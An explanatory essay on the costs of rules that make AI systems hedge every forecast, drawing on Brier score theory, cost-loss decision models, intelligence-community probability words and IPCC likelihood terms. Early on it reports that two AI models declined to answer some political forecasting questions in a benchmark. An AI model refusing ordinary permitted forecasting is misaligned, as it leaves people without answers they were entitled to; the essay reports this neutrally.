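# The costs of requiring AI systems to hedge every forecast

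## What a required hedge does to a forecast

A hedge is any word, sentence or number that signals that a statement may turn out wrong. Human forecasters have long hedged by rule or by habit. Climate scientists pick from a fixed list of likelihood words, and investment firms print a warning beside their projections. AI systems now make forecasts too, on matters from elections to delivery dates, and a regulator or developer could require them to hedge every statement they make about the future, however confident they are. Such a rule would be meant to keep readers from mistaking an estimate for a fact, but it could also make a forecast with a 95% chance of coming true look the same to them as one with a 55% chance.

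Suppose an importer asks a chatbot whether dockworkers will strike at her port next month, and the chatbot's estimate is 90%. A rule could make the chatbot hedge in any of four ways:

- Add a fixed sentence. The importer reads "90%", and after it a line warning that forecasts can be wrong.
- Move the number toward 50%. The importer reads "70%".
- Replace the number with a vague word. The importer reads that a strike "is possible".
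- Decline to forecast. The importer reads that the chatbot cannot predict strikes.

Some AI models already refuse to make certain forecasts. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) put 287 questions about coming events to agents built on eight AI models. Two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol, declined to answer some of the political questions. The researchers scored each model only on the questions it answered, so refusing did not lower its score.

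The four forms differ in how much they reveal about the forecaster's confidence. A blanket hedge is the same on every forecast, while a varying hedge gets stronger as confidence falls. A disclaimer, a fixed general warning such as the line under a chat window saying that the chatbot can make mistakes, is a blanket hedge, though it may appear beside a number that varies. Vague words can be either kind. A chatbot that answers "possible" to every question gives a blanket hedge, while one that chooses among "almost certain", "likely" and "unlikely" still tells the reader which events are more likely, though less precisely than numbers would. Numbers still vary after a rule pulls them toward 50%. If the rule halves each number's distance from 50%, then 90% becomes 70% and 60% becomes 55%.

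### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so 70% of the events it calls 70% likely occur. Calibration alone is a weak test. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster gives 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, and another gives 50% every day. Both are calibrated, because it rains on half of the days with a 50% forecast, but the constant 50% doesn't help anyone decide when to hang out the washing. It lacks resolution, the degree to which a forecaster separates more likely events from less likely ones.

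The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, takes account of both. It is the average, over all events, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. The forecaster who gets every day right scores 0, and anyone who always gives 50% scores 0.25, because the difference is always 0.5.

In 1973 Allan Murphy, a specialist in the evaluation of weather forecasts, split the score into three parts:

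Brier score = calibration error − resolution + outcome uncertainty

To compute the parts, one puts all forecasts with the same stated probability into one group. Let P be the probability stated in a group, f the share of its events that happened, and F the share of all events that happened. Then:

- calibration error is the average of (f − P)² over the groups, with each group weighted by its size;
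- resolution is the average of (f − F)², weighted in the same way;
- outcome uncertainty is F × (1 − F).

The forecaster cannot affect outcome uncertainty, which peaks at 0.25 when half of the events happen. Meteorologists often call the calibration error "reliability", which is confusing because a reliable forecaster has a reliability term of zero.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* reduces Murphy's long proof to one line by scoring three sets of forecasts against the same outcomes. Let A be the score of the forecasts as issued, B the score of corrected forecasts, in which each stated number is replaced with how often the event occurred when that number was stated, and C the score of always forecasting the base rate, the event's overall frequency. By simple algebra, A = (A − B) − (C − B) + C, and these three terms equal Murphy's. Calibration error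 (A − B) is therefore the improvement from correcting the forecasts, and resolution (C − B) is the improvement of the corrected forecasts over always forecasting the base rate.

A hedging rule can damage calibration or resolution, but damage to calibration is much easier to repair. Zhu and Ebert, two specialists in forecast evaluation, write that statistical correction can in principle always restore calibration but cannot improve resolution. Once two different situations carry the same label, changing that label cannot distinguish them.

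### The four hedges applied to the same forecasts

Suppose the importer asks many questions about strikes, storms and late ships. Half of the events have a 90% chance of happening and half have a 10% chance, and the chatbot knows which is which. Overall, half the events will happen, so outcome uncertainty is 0.25 for every hedge. The hedges score as follows.

| What the importer receives | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
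|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 10%, with no hedge | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 90% or 10% and a fixed sentence, which she ignores | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 70% or 30% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| One vague phrase for every event, which she reads as 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| No forecast, so that she assumes the base rate of 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The shrunken forecasts are no longer calibrated, but they keep all of their resolution. An importer who knows the rule can undo it by doubling each number's distance from 50%. If she doesn't know the rule, she can still undo it with a record of past forecasts. Foster and Hart prove that it is enough to replace each forecast with the frequency of the event on the earlier occasions when the forecaster gave that same number, even if the pattern of events changes over time. After a few dozen questions, she would find that events forecast at 70% happen about nine times in ten.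 Someone who asks a chatbot a single question has no such record and will read the 70% as the actual probability.

The way a rule shrinks forecasts also affects whether the importer can tell them apart. Limiting forecasts to between 30% and 70% would have produced the same two numbers here. But if the chatbot had also given some events a 75% chance, the limit would have turned both 75% and 90% into 70%, and the importer could not have distinguished those events. Halving each forecast's distance from 50% never gives two different forecasts the same number.

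The single phrase is perfectly calibrated, because half of the events that the chatbot calls "possible" do happen, as the importer assumes. All the loss is in resolution, which falls to zero. A record of past answers would not help her, because the chatbot always gives the same answer. She is in the same position as if it had refused every question. The same problem affects forecasts that readers reduce to a yes or a no. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) notes that models giving 0.55 and 0.95 for an event make the same binary prediction with very different confidence. Readers cannot see that difference if one phrase covers both figures.

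The score stays at 0.09 if people ignore the fixed sentence, but it rises to 0.13 if they respond by trusting every number half as much, because they then shrink the forecasts themselves. Since the sentence is the same on every forecast, it gives them no reason to discount sound estimates less than shaky ones.

Specialists in forecast evaluation use the word "hedging" more narrowly than most people do. Jolliffe and Stephenson's *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* explains that a forecaster hedges by stating a probability other than the one they believe. Of the four forms, only moving the number clearly fits that definition. The Brier score, where lower is better, penalizes it. A forecaster who believes q and states p can expect a score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)², and the last term is zero only when p equals q. Stating 70% while believing 90% adds 0.2², or 0.04, which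 is the calibration error in the table. An AI developer who trained a model on the Brier score and then required it to move its stated probabilities away from its own estimates would be working against the training.

### What the hedge costs a reader who has to act

How much the importer has lost depends on what she does with the forecast, which a difference of 0.04 or 0.16 in a score does not measure. Meteorologists have used a simple model of such decisions since the early twentieth century. In this model, an adverse event would cause a loss L, and a precaution prevents that loss entirely but costs C whether or not the event happens. Going without the precaution costs pL on average, where p is the chance of the event. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, a note for users of European weather forecasts, give the resulting rule: act when p is greater than C/L. That ratio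 is the reader's action threshold.

Suppose the importer can avoid a loss of 100 by paying 20 to reroute a shipment. Rerouting is then worthwhile when the probability of the loss is above 20%. With the plain numbers, she reroutes when the chatbot gives 90%, which costs 20, and doesn't when it gives 10%, which costs 10 on average. Over the whole run, she pays an average of 15 per event. With the shrunken numbers, she sees either 70% or 30%. Both are above 20%, so she reroutes every time and pays 20 per event. She does the same with the single phrase, which she reads as 50%.

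The importer could have kept her cost to 20 per event without any forecast by always rerouting. With perfect forecasts, she would have spent 10 per event, because she would have rerouted only in the half of cases where trouble came. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, measures forecasts on a scale where 0 means no saving compared with knowing only the base rate and 1 means the saving from a perfect forecast. On that scale, the plain numbers score 0.5 for her, and both hedged versions score 0.

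A second importer differs only in that she pays 50 to reroute the same shipment, so her threshold is 50%. She reroutes at 90% and does nothing at 10%, for an average cost of 30 per event. She makes the same choices at 70% and 30%, so the shrunken numbers cost her nothing. The single phrase costs her far more than it cost the first importer, because her average rises from 30 to 50 whether she always reroutes or never does.

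In this example, the shrunken numbers do harm only when the reader's threshold lies between 10% and 30% or between 70% and 90%, where the rule moves a forecast from one side of the threshold to the other. The single phrase does harm at every threshold from 10% to 90%. If all readers stand to lose 100 and their thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the shrunken numbers add 2 to the average cost per event and the single phrase adds 8. These figures are the rises in the Brier score, 0.04 and 0.16, multiplied by 50. They match because a rescaled version of the Brier score equals the average economic value of the forecasts over all cost-loss ratios, a 1966 result of Murphy's that Palmer and Richardson cite. The score is therefore a fair summary for a public whose thresholds are unknown, though it is a poor guide to what a particular reader gains or loses.

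Real thresholds do not seem to be spread evenly. The studies that Richardson collected put them at 3% for drying raisins, 2 to 5% for protecting orchards, 1 to 12% for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 12.5% for gritting winter roads. People making these decisions have a cheap way to avoid a large loss. They need forecasters to tell small chances from very small ones, so moving the numbers toward 50% is especially bad for them. For example, an orchard might have a 1% chance of frost on half of its nights and a 15% chance on the other half. If protecting the trees costs 5 a night and frost could cause a loss of 100, the grower's threshold is 5%. With the plain numbers, the grower protects the trees only on the riskier nights, for an average cost of 3 a night, including expected frost losses. Moving the forecasts halfway to 50% turns them into 25.5% and 32.5%, so the grower protects the trees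 every night and pays 5. Moving them halfway to the base rate of 8% would instead give 4.5% and 11.5%, and the grower would act just as with the plain numbers.

Because readers' thresholds differ, the forecaster cannot hedge on their behalf. A caution that suits the pilot is wrong for someone whose precaution costs nearly as much as the damage it would prevent. Wilks, a meteorologist, considers probabilities essential for keeping the forecaster's role separate from the decision maker's, so that the forecaster supplies the probability and the person who would bear the loss from a mistake decides how much risk to accept. A rule that requires an AI system to shade its probabilities makes the system take over part of the decision maker's role without knowing anyone's costs.

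Calibration limits a reader's regret, which is the amount she would have saved, in hindsight, by choosing the best fixed response to each stated probability instead of taking it at face value. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proves that when forecasts are calibrated, average regret shrinks to zero in the long run for all readers at once, provided their costs and benefits are bounded. The importer with the 20% threshold has a regret of 5 per event under the shrunken numbers, because she would have done better to treat "30%" as a reason to do nothing. Under the single phrase she has no regret, because no other response to it would have been cheaper, but she still pays 20, the same as under the shrunken numbers. A chatbot that hedged everything in the same words could therefore pass a calibration test and satisfy the theorem while being useless to her.

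### When the forecaster is overconfident

All of this assumed that the chatbot's unhedged forecasts match the true chances. Suppose instead that it gives 95% and 5% when the true chances are 70% and 30%. Its calibration error is 0.0625 and its resolution is only 0.04, so its Brier score is 0.2725, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

The importer with the 20% threshold loses money by relying on these confident forecasts. When the chatbot gives 95%, she reroutes and pays 20. When it gives 5%, she does nothing and pays 30 on average, because trouble comes 30% of the time. Her average cost is 25 per event. If the chatbot had answered "possible" to everything, she would have rerouted every time and paid 20. Even a flat refusal to forecast would have served her better than the confident numbers.

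Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, gives the general conditions for doctors who use a risk model to decide whom to treat. Following the model beats treating everybody only if the patients it leaves untreated fall ill at a rate below the treatment threshold. It beats treating nobody only if the patients it selects fall ill at a rate above the threshold. The overconfident chatbot fails the first condition for the importer, whose threshold is 20%, because the events it rates as too unlikely to act on happen 30% of the time. It fails the second for a reader whose threshold is 80%, because the events it puts at 95% happen only 70% of the time.

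When the chatbot is overconfident, moving its forecasts toward 50% helps. Halving their distance from 50% turns 95% and 5% into 72.5% and 27.5%, which are close to the true probabilities, and the Brier score drops to 0.21. Both forecasts are now above 20%, so the importer reroutes every time and pays 20, the best possible result with such weak information. Hedging therefore saves her 5 per event, the same amount it cost her when the chatbot was calibrated.

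The importer whose precaution costs 50 still does worse with the single phrase, which costs her 50 per event, than with the overconfident numbers, which cost her 40. Those numbers are badly wrong in size but fall on the right sides of her threshold. The shrunken numbers also cost her 40. When a forecaster is known to be overconfident, correcting the numbers therefore gives these two readers every benefit of the blanket phrase and still separates likelier events from less likely ones. Hoessly makes a related point about medical models: recalibration can often fix poor calibration without a new model, whereas a model that cannot distinguish between patients usually needs better data or has to be rebuilt.

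Whether a required hedge helps or harms depends on how well calibrated the forecaster was before the rule, the reader's threshold for acting on a forecast, and whether the hedge varies with the forecaster's confidence. People writing a rule for every forecast can't know the first two, so they can choose only whether the hedge varies with confidence.

### The case for requiring a hedge on everything

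The best argument for a blanket rule is that, without one, an AI system may not give the plain probabilities assumed in the comparison so far. Many answers about the future contain no probability. A chatbot that rounds its 90% to "yes" and its 10% to "no" worsens its Brier score only slightly, from 0.09 to 0.10. But a reader with a threshold of 5%, like the orchard grower, responds to the "no" by skipping a precaution that costs 5, and bears an average loss of 10. Over the whole run she pays an average of 7.5 per event, while the same vague phrase on every forecast would have kept her cost at 5. If low thresholds are as common as Richardson's examples suggest, many readers are better off with a vague warning than with a yes-or-no answer that is right nine times in ten.

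Fluency makes this worse. A language model can write about next year's interest rates as assuredly as last year's, and people may follow it when it is wrong, which researchers call overreliance. Adding numbers may not prevent this. Li and colleagues warn that users tend to trust calibrated-looking figures more than their reliability warrants, especially in finance and policy, where a confident probability can lead to real spending. They offer this as a caution about deployment, and their experiments tested only models, not users. But if they are right, a rule that merely required a number with every forecast could make overreliance worse, whereas readers who doubt every forecast a little are at least protected from trusting an overconfident 5%.

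A blanket rule is also easy to enforce, since an inspector can read one answer and see whether the hedge is there. Checking whether events a system gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time requires gathering many forecasts, waiting for the outcomes or carefully reconstructing a past date, and repeating the work for each new model. Accuracy scores can't replace this work, because similarly accurate systems can differ in calibration. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 came within a point of GPT-6 Astra on a 100-point accuracy index but had nearly twice its calibration error, 0.110 against 0.058. On the day a model comes out, a regulator may have no better evidence about its confidence than the developer's word, and requiring the same caution of every system is a precaution against that uncertainty.

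The inspector can easily check the wording. But a chatbot that gives 95% for an event with a 70% chance, and adds the required sentence, complies with the rule as fully as one whose 95% is right.

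## Vague words and numbers in intelligence estimates

In March 1951, the US intelligence agencies sent policymakers a joint estimate of whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year. Its key judgment was that an attack was "a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that oversaw the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board the same question. Their answers, he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed to the wording. It was the 29th estimate in the series, and Kent began to wonder in how many of the others the board had agreed on the wording but disagreed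 about the odds.

Ten years later, similar wording misled President Kennedy about the planned invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs, as Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) recount in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed forces, privately gave the invasion about a 30% chance of success, but their written report gave it "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favorable odds and authorized the invasion.

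Readers may fill such gaps with what they already believe. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* re-examines a study in which people read intelligence reports and estimated the probabilities the reports implied. Those estimates correlated strongly with the readers' own forecasts.

When the evidence supports an estimate of the odds, Kent wanted writers to choose one of five phrases: "almost certain" (about 93%), "probable" (75%), "chances about even" (50%), "probably not" (30%) or "almost certainly not" (7%), each with a margin of 5 to 12 percentage points. When it doesn't, he wanted them to call the event "possible", with no modifier. Kent hoped that the bare word would prompt readers to make contingency plans, but warned that readers might not respond to it if writers had often used it for trivial possibilities. A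 rule that put the word on every forecast would weaken its effect in the same way.

Kent also noticed that colleagues who felt "it is likely" sounded too bold put "we believe" in front of it as a blanket hedge, without meaning to change the odds. But his list of synonyms treated "we believe" as a synonym for "probable". A reader who took both expressions literally and multiplied 75% by 75% would get 56%.

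Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called "poets", thought a fixed vocabulary gave language a bogus precision. Kent sided with the "mathematicians", who favored one, though he conceded that many readers were poets too and would miss a careful writer's exact meaning. He gave up trying to get the agencies to agree on a vocabulary.

### The bands of Directive 203

Congress returned to the problem after the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs. According to the National Intelligence University, a 2004 law required reviews of whether intelligence reports "properly caveat" their judgments, and Intelligence Community Directive 203 turned this into a standard for analysts in 2007. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, replaced the directive in 2015 and has since made minor amendments. ODNI's *Analytic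 Standards* (2015) requires analysts who state a likelihood to use one of these two sets of terms:

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
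| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The scale excludes 0 and 100%, so every likelihood an analyst states on it is hedged. Unlike a disclaimer, this hedge varies with the analyst's judgment. Under the directive, analysts also should not avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong, which rules out answering "possible" whenever a question is hard.

Analysts may also state how much confidence they have in the basis for a judgment, but not in the same sentence as the likelihood, because the two are easy to confuse. Most people would put the chance of heads on a fair coin at 50% with high confidence, while an analyst relying on a single informant might put the chance of a coup at 50% with low confidence.

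A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, calls the scale restrictive and cumbersome, and doubts that it is worth debating whether an event is "likely" or "very likely". The distinction doesn't matter to a customer who would act at any probability above 50%, but a customer who would act only above 80% needs to know which one the analyst means. A customer who would act above 30% cannot tell whether to act on an event described as "unlikely".

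### What coarser labels cost

Friedman, Baker and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when labels like these replace numbers. They used data from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The 1,832 people in the sample made 888,328 numerical probability forecasts on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

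The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 100% into bands and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band. They chose the bands to match ways in which analysts already write:

- Two equal bands stand for verbs such as "we assess" and "we judge", which the 2002 estimate on Iraq attached to its claims about chemical and biological weapons. These verbs imply that a claim is probably true and reveal nothing more about its chances.
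- Three equal bands stand for low, moderate and high confidence, which many analysts use as if they were probabilities.
- Seven equal bands follow an earlier official list of probability words.
- The last scheme uses the seven unequal bands of Directive 203.

For each question, the researchers then calculated the percentage by which rounding worsened the group's Brier score. The table gives the averages.

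| Forecasters | Brier score before rounding | Directive 203 | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained people working in groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters, the top 2% of performers in each year, lost the most accuracy under every scheme. Their percentage losses are large partly because their Brier scores were low to begin with. Suppose a superforecaster correctly gives an event a 2% chance. The expected Brier score is 0.0196. Two bands turn the 2% into 25% and raise the expected score to 0.0725, nearly four times as high. Directive 203 turns it into 3%, which adds only 0.0001. A few questions with very large increases also pull up the averages.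 On the median question, superforecasters' scores worsened by 142% with two bands and by 1.7% with the directive's bands.

The people, questions and outcomes stayed the same, so the added error comes entirely from the labels. Some of it could be calibration error, because a midpoint may poorly represent the forecasts in its band. But the findings held when the researchers instead replaced each forecast with the average for its band, so the loss comes mainly from erasing differences in confidence, which lowers resolution.

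The directive and the seven equal bands both use seven labels, but the directive reduced superforecasters' accuracy far less on average. The directive's bands are narrow at the ends of the scale, where small differences matter most to people who would act on a low probability. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precision improved accuracy especially for very rare events. A rule that requires a hedge on every forecast can therefore do little harm to accuracy if forecasters have enough grades of hedge to choose from. The study didn't test a scheme with one label for every forecast, but readers who took such a label to mean 50% would get a score of 0.25, which is worse than the 0.153 for all forecasters' original numbers and the 0.093 for the superforecasters'.

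Kent tried a scale of eleven phrases but abandoned it because he thought the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. The average superforecaster could reliably use about eleven probability bands. This ability was associated with practice, teamwork and an hour of training in probability. Education and numeracy made no measurable difference once the researchers controlled for forecasting skill.

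For the most extreme forecasts by people who were not superforecasters, rounding to seven equal bands worsened accuracy on average but improved it slightly at the median. Rounding can help someone who says 99% too readily, because it lowers the forecast to 93%. The forecasters were volunteers who made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed, so the results may not carry over to estimates that look years ahead.

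In another respect, the study probably understates how much is lost by using words, because it assumes that every reader takes a phrase to mean the midpoint of its band. The members of Kent's board had not agreed even roughly on what "serious possibility" meant, and Wark's survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found much disagreement about most terms other than "probable" and its close equivalents.

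### Cautious forecasts in Canada

Professional analysts can also hedge too much within a graded scale. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for a Canadian government intelligence unit. Between 2005 and 2011, the analysts attached numbers on a nine-point scale, from 0 to 10 chances in 10, to forecasts in internal versions of their reports. The finished reports for policymakers left the numbers out. Experts from outside the division later determined which events had happened.

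The forecasts were very good. About 94% fell on the correct side of 50%, and the Brier score was 0.074 (a calibration error of 0.016, minus a resolution of 0.182, plus an outcome uncertainty of 0.240). Most of the calibration error came from underconfidence. Events the analysts considered likely happened more often than they forecast, and events they considered unlikely happened less often.

These analysts were more underconfident on harder questions, although difficulty usually makes people overconfident. They were also more underconfident on the questions that mattered more to policymakers, where a clear answer was most useful. Mandel and Barnes suggest that the cause was a professional norm of caution, since analysts have to defend their judgments to managers and skeptical officials. The analysts made few forecasts between 40% and 60%, so the norm did not push them toward 50%.

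To correct the numbers, Mandel and Barnes used extremizing, which moves probabilities away from 50%. A stated probability f becomes

fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

where any value of a above 1 makes the forecast more extreme. The best value was 2.2, which turns 75% into 92%. The typical gap between a stated probability and the actual frequency fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. Resolution stays the same, so the Brier score drops to about 0.060. Moving each result to the nearest point on the unit's own scale worked almost as well, with a gap of 4.6 points, though it merged "9 in 10" with certainty.

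Mandel and Barnes chose the value 2.2 to fit the same forecasts they then corrected, so the correction would probably improve new forecasts less. They advise other organizations not to extremize before studying their own records, and they note that policymakers who already allow for an agency's caution might correct the numbers a second time. They think overconfidence usually harms an intelligence service more than underconfidence does. Their follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, again found very good calibration and some underconfidence, this time in 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words.

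### Do numbers embolden decision-makers?

Many intelligence officials think that numbers would mislead more than vague phrases. Mark Lowenthal, in a leading textbook on intelligence, warns that numbers convey "a degree of precision that does not exist". A 2007 US estimate on Iraq gave its judgments in words on the grounds that numerical ratings would imply too much rigor. The Defense Intelligence Agency tried percentages in two of its main product lines in 1976, according to the CIA, but by 2015 it was telling its analysts that it did not condone them. Officials fear that a commander who would hesitate over a raid that is "likely" to succeed will approve one with a "65%" chance, because the number seems to rest on firmer evidence.

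In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested whether stating chances in numbers instead of words affects support for a decision. Their participants were military officers and civilian officials at two US military colleges, and members of the public. Participants read about a possible hostage rescue, drone strike or aid mission. Some saw the chances in words and others in numbers. All participants then rated, on seven-point scales, their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information.

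Numbers did not make people more willing to act. Among 1,458 members of the public, average support for acting was 0.45 points lower with numbers. Among 199 officials who read only the hostage story, support for acting fell from 5.33 to 4.52, while support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. In the main group of 208 officials, support for acting fell by only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. Even when the chances looked good, numbers did not reliably raise support.

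The result is weaker evidence for bare numbers than it may seem. Both versions of the hostage story stressed that the analysts' judgments were subjective and rested on incomplete information, so the experiment did not test numbers without a disclaimer. Some of the added caution could also have come from numbers that sounded worse than the words they replaced. One version called harm to civilians "unlikely" and the other put the chance at 35%, but in an earlier review that the researchers cite, people typically took "unlikely" to mean about 16%. The researchers also acknowledge that more caution is not always better, because sometimes the right decision is to act on incomplete information.

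A second experiment partly supported the objection. The main group of officials and 1,561 members of the public estimated the chances that 35 statements about world affairs were true, most of them about present or past facts. Officials who answered in percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who chose among seven phrases, and the gap among the public was 11%. People who used numbers gave more extreme answers. Officials' estimates averaged 26 points from 50% with numbers and 19 points with words. Other ways of converting the phrases into numbers shrank the officials' gap to 6 or 8%.

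The weakest forecasters accounted for much of the difference between words and numbers. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser found no significant difference among participants who scored better than the median, and they suspect that training would reduce the problem. The finding is compatible with the losses in the rounding study, where people had already thought in numbers before the researchers rounded their answers. Rounding a careful forecaster's number discards information, even though choosing from a short list of phrases can restrain a careless forecaster.

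A later and larger study found that using words instead of numbers did little to prevent overconfidence. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 national security officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time. When they had to use words, 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false. Most questions concerned current facts, but the overconfidence was even greater in the smaller set of forecasts.

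These officials should have been more cautious. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them scored worse than 0.25, so most would have done better by answering "50%" to everything. The two groups may have erred in opposite directions partly because the officials answered a survey from intuition, while managers and other experts had reviewed the Canadian analysts' forecasts. A rule that pulled every probability toward 50% would have improved the officials' answers but made the Canadian forecasts worse.

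Friedman also told some of the officials about the bias before the survey. They spent an average of two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident and looking at a graph of the errors. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who did not get this feedback. That was a clear improvement, but they still scored worse than if they had answered 50% to every question.

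The officials' judgments still contained information that would have been lost if they had always answered 50%. Statements they put at 10% were true 32% of the time, compared with 57% for those they put at 90%. Replacing the stated numbers with these frequencies would give Brier scores of 0.218 and 0.245 on the two sets of statements. The second is barely better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%, but a reader who acts only when the probability is above 40% could still tell which statements to act on.

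## The required likelihood words of climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, also gives its authors an official list of probability words. In the 2007 report, for example, they called it "very likely" that heat waves would keep becoming more frequent. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, define seven terms:

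| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| virtually certain | 99–100% |
| very likely | 90–100% |
| likely | 66–100% |
| about as likely as not | 33–66% |
| unlikely | 0–33% |
| very unlikely | 0–10% |
| exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may add "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%) where they need them. The ranges overlap, unlike the bands of Directive 203. An event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely", so a cautious author can choose the weaker word without breaking the rule. A reader of "likely" therefore cannot tell whether the author meant 70% or 95%.

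A separate scale of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high", describes how well founded a finding is. Authors choose a level by judging how good the evidence is and how well it agrees, so the level is not a probability. They should give an event a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high, and they then don't have to state the confidence. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they say so and give neither a confidence level nor a likelihood. They should not write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know.

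How precisely scientists express their uncertainty depends on the evidence. If they know only whether a quantity will rise or fall, they state their confidence in the direction. If they can give a range for the quantity, they attach a likelihood to it, and if they have a full probability distribution, they should show it. When the information is good enough, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer an explicit probability range, such as 90–95%, to any of the likelihood words.

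The IPCC lets authors state a finding as plain fact when the evidence for it is overwhelming. They should leave out most findings in which they have low confidence, unless the subject is of major concern. A rule that made an AI system hedge every forecast, however confident, would be stricter than the IPCC's rule for climate scientists.

### What readers take the words to mean

Likelihood words help large groups of authors because scientists who disagree about a probability can often agree on a vague term. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested how the public interprets these words. The researchers showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences from the 2007 report, four of them reworded. For each sentence, the volunteers moved a slider to the probability they thought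 the report's authors meant, then marked the lowest and highest values the authors could have meant. One group saw only the sentences, and a second could open the IPCC's table defining the words at any time. A third group saw the official range beside each word, and a fourth saw a narrower range within it.

A larger study in 2014 tested eight sentences on 25 samples of the public, in 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) gives the total as almost 11,000 valid responses. Some participants could consult the IPCC's table, while others saw the official range inside each sentence. The table below gives the typical reading in the first study and the share of readings that fell within the official range in the second.

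| Term | Official range | Median reading in 2009, no numbers in the sentence | Median reading in 2009, with numbers | Within the range in 2014, no numbers in the sentence | Within the range in 2014, with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% | 19% | 37% |
| likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% | 38% | 48% |
| unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% | 37% | 43% |
| very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% | 16% | 32% |

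In all 25 samples, readers took the statements to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended. Most readers put "very likely" at around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. Their interpretations had much the same effect as a rule that moves every forecast toward 50%.

The required words also obscured differences between probabilities. When the sentences gave no numbers, the median interpretation in 2009 was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely", so the typical reader missed the intended distinction. The importer, who reroutes her shipment if the chance of a strike is above 20%, would reroute it on hearing that a strike was "very unlikely", although the phrase officially means a chance of at most 10%. Some of the sentences contained awkward double negatives, but Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences among sentences that used the same term.

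Readers also disagreed with one another. A quarter of the 2009 volunteers put "very likely" below 70%, and 64% of those who saw no numbers in the text ranked at least one pair of terms in the wrong order. Age, sex and attitudes to climate change explained little of the disagreement. Budescu and colleagues call the result an "illusion of communication", because people assume everyone else understands the words as they do.

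Printing the range in the sentence helped most with the extreme terms, where it roughly doubled the share of correct readings in 2014. It also made readings more similar across languages. But about six in ten readings still fell outside the printed range. Making the table available on request helped less. In 2009 it raised the share of volunteers whose lowest and highest values both fit the official range from 6% to 14%, averaged over the four main terms.

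Directive 203's terms show the same pattern. Readers' interpretations agreed with the directive 66% of the time when the range appeared in brackets after each term, compared with 32% when they saw no ranges. Neither a link to the full table nor a note that appeared under the cursor substantially improved agreement. Numerical ranges therefore help readers much more when they appear in the sentence than when they appear in a legend on a separate page.

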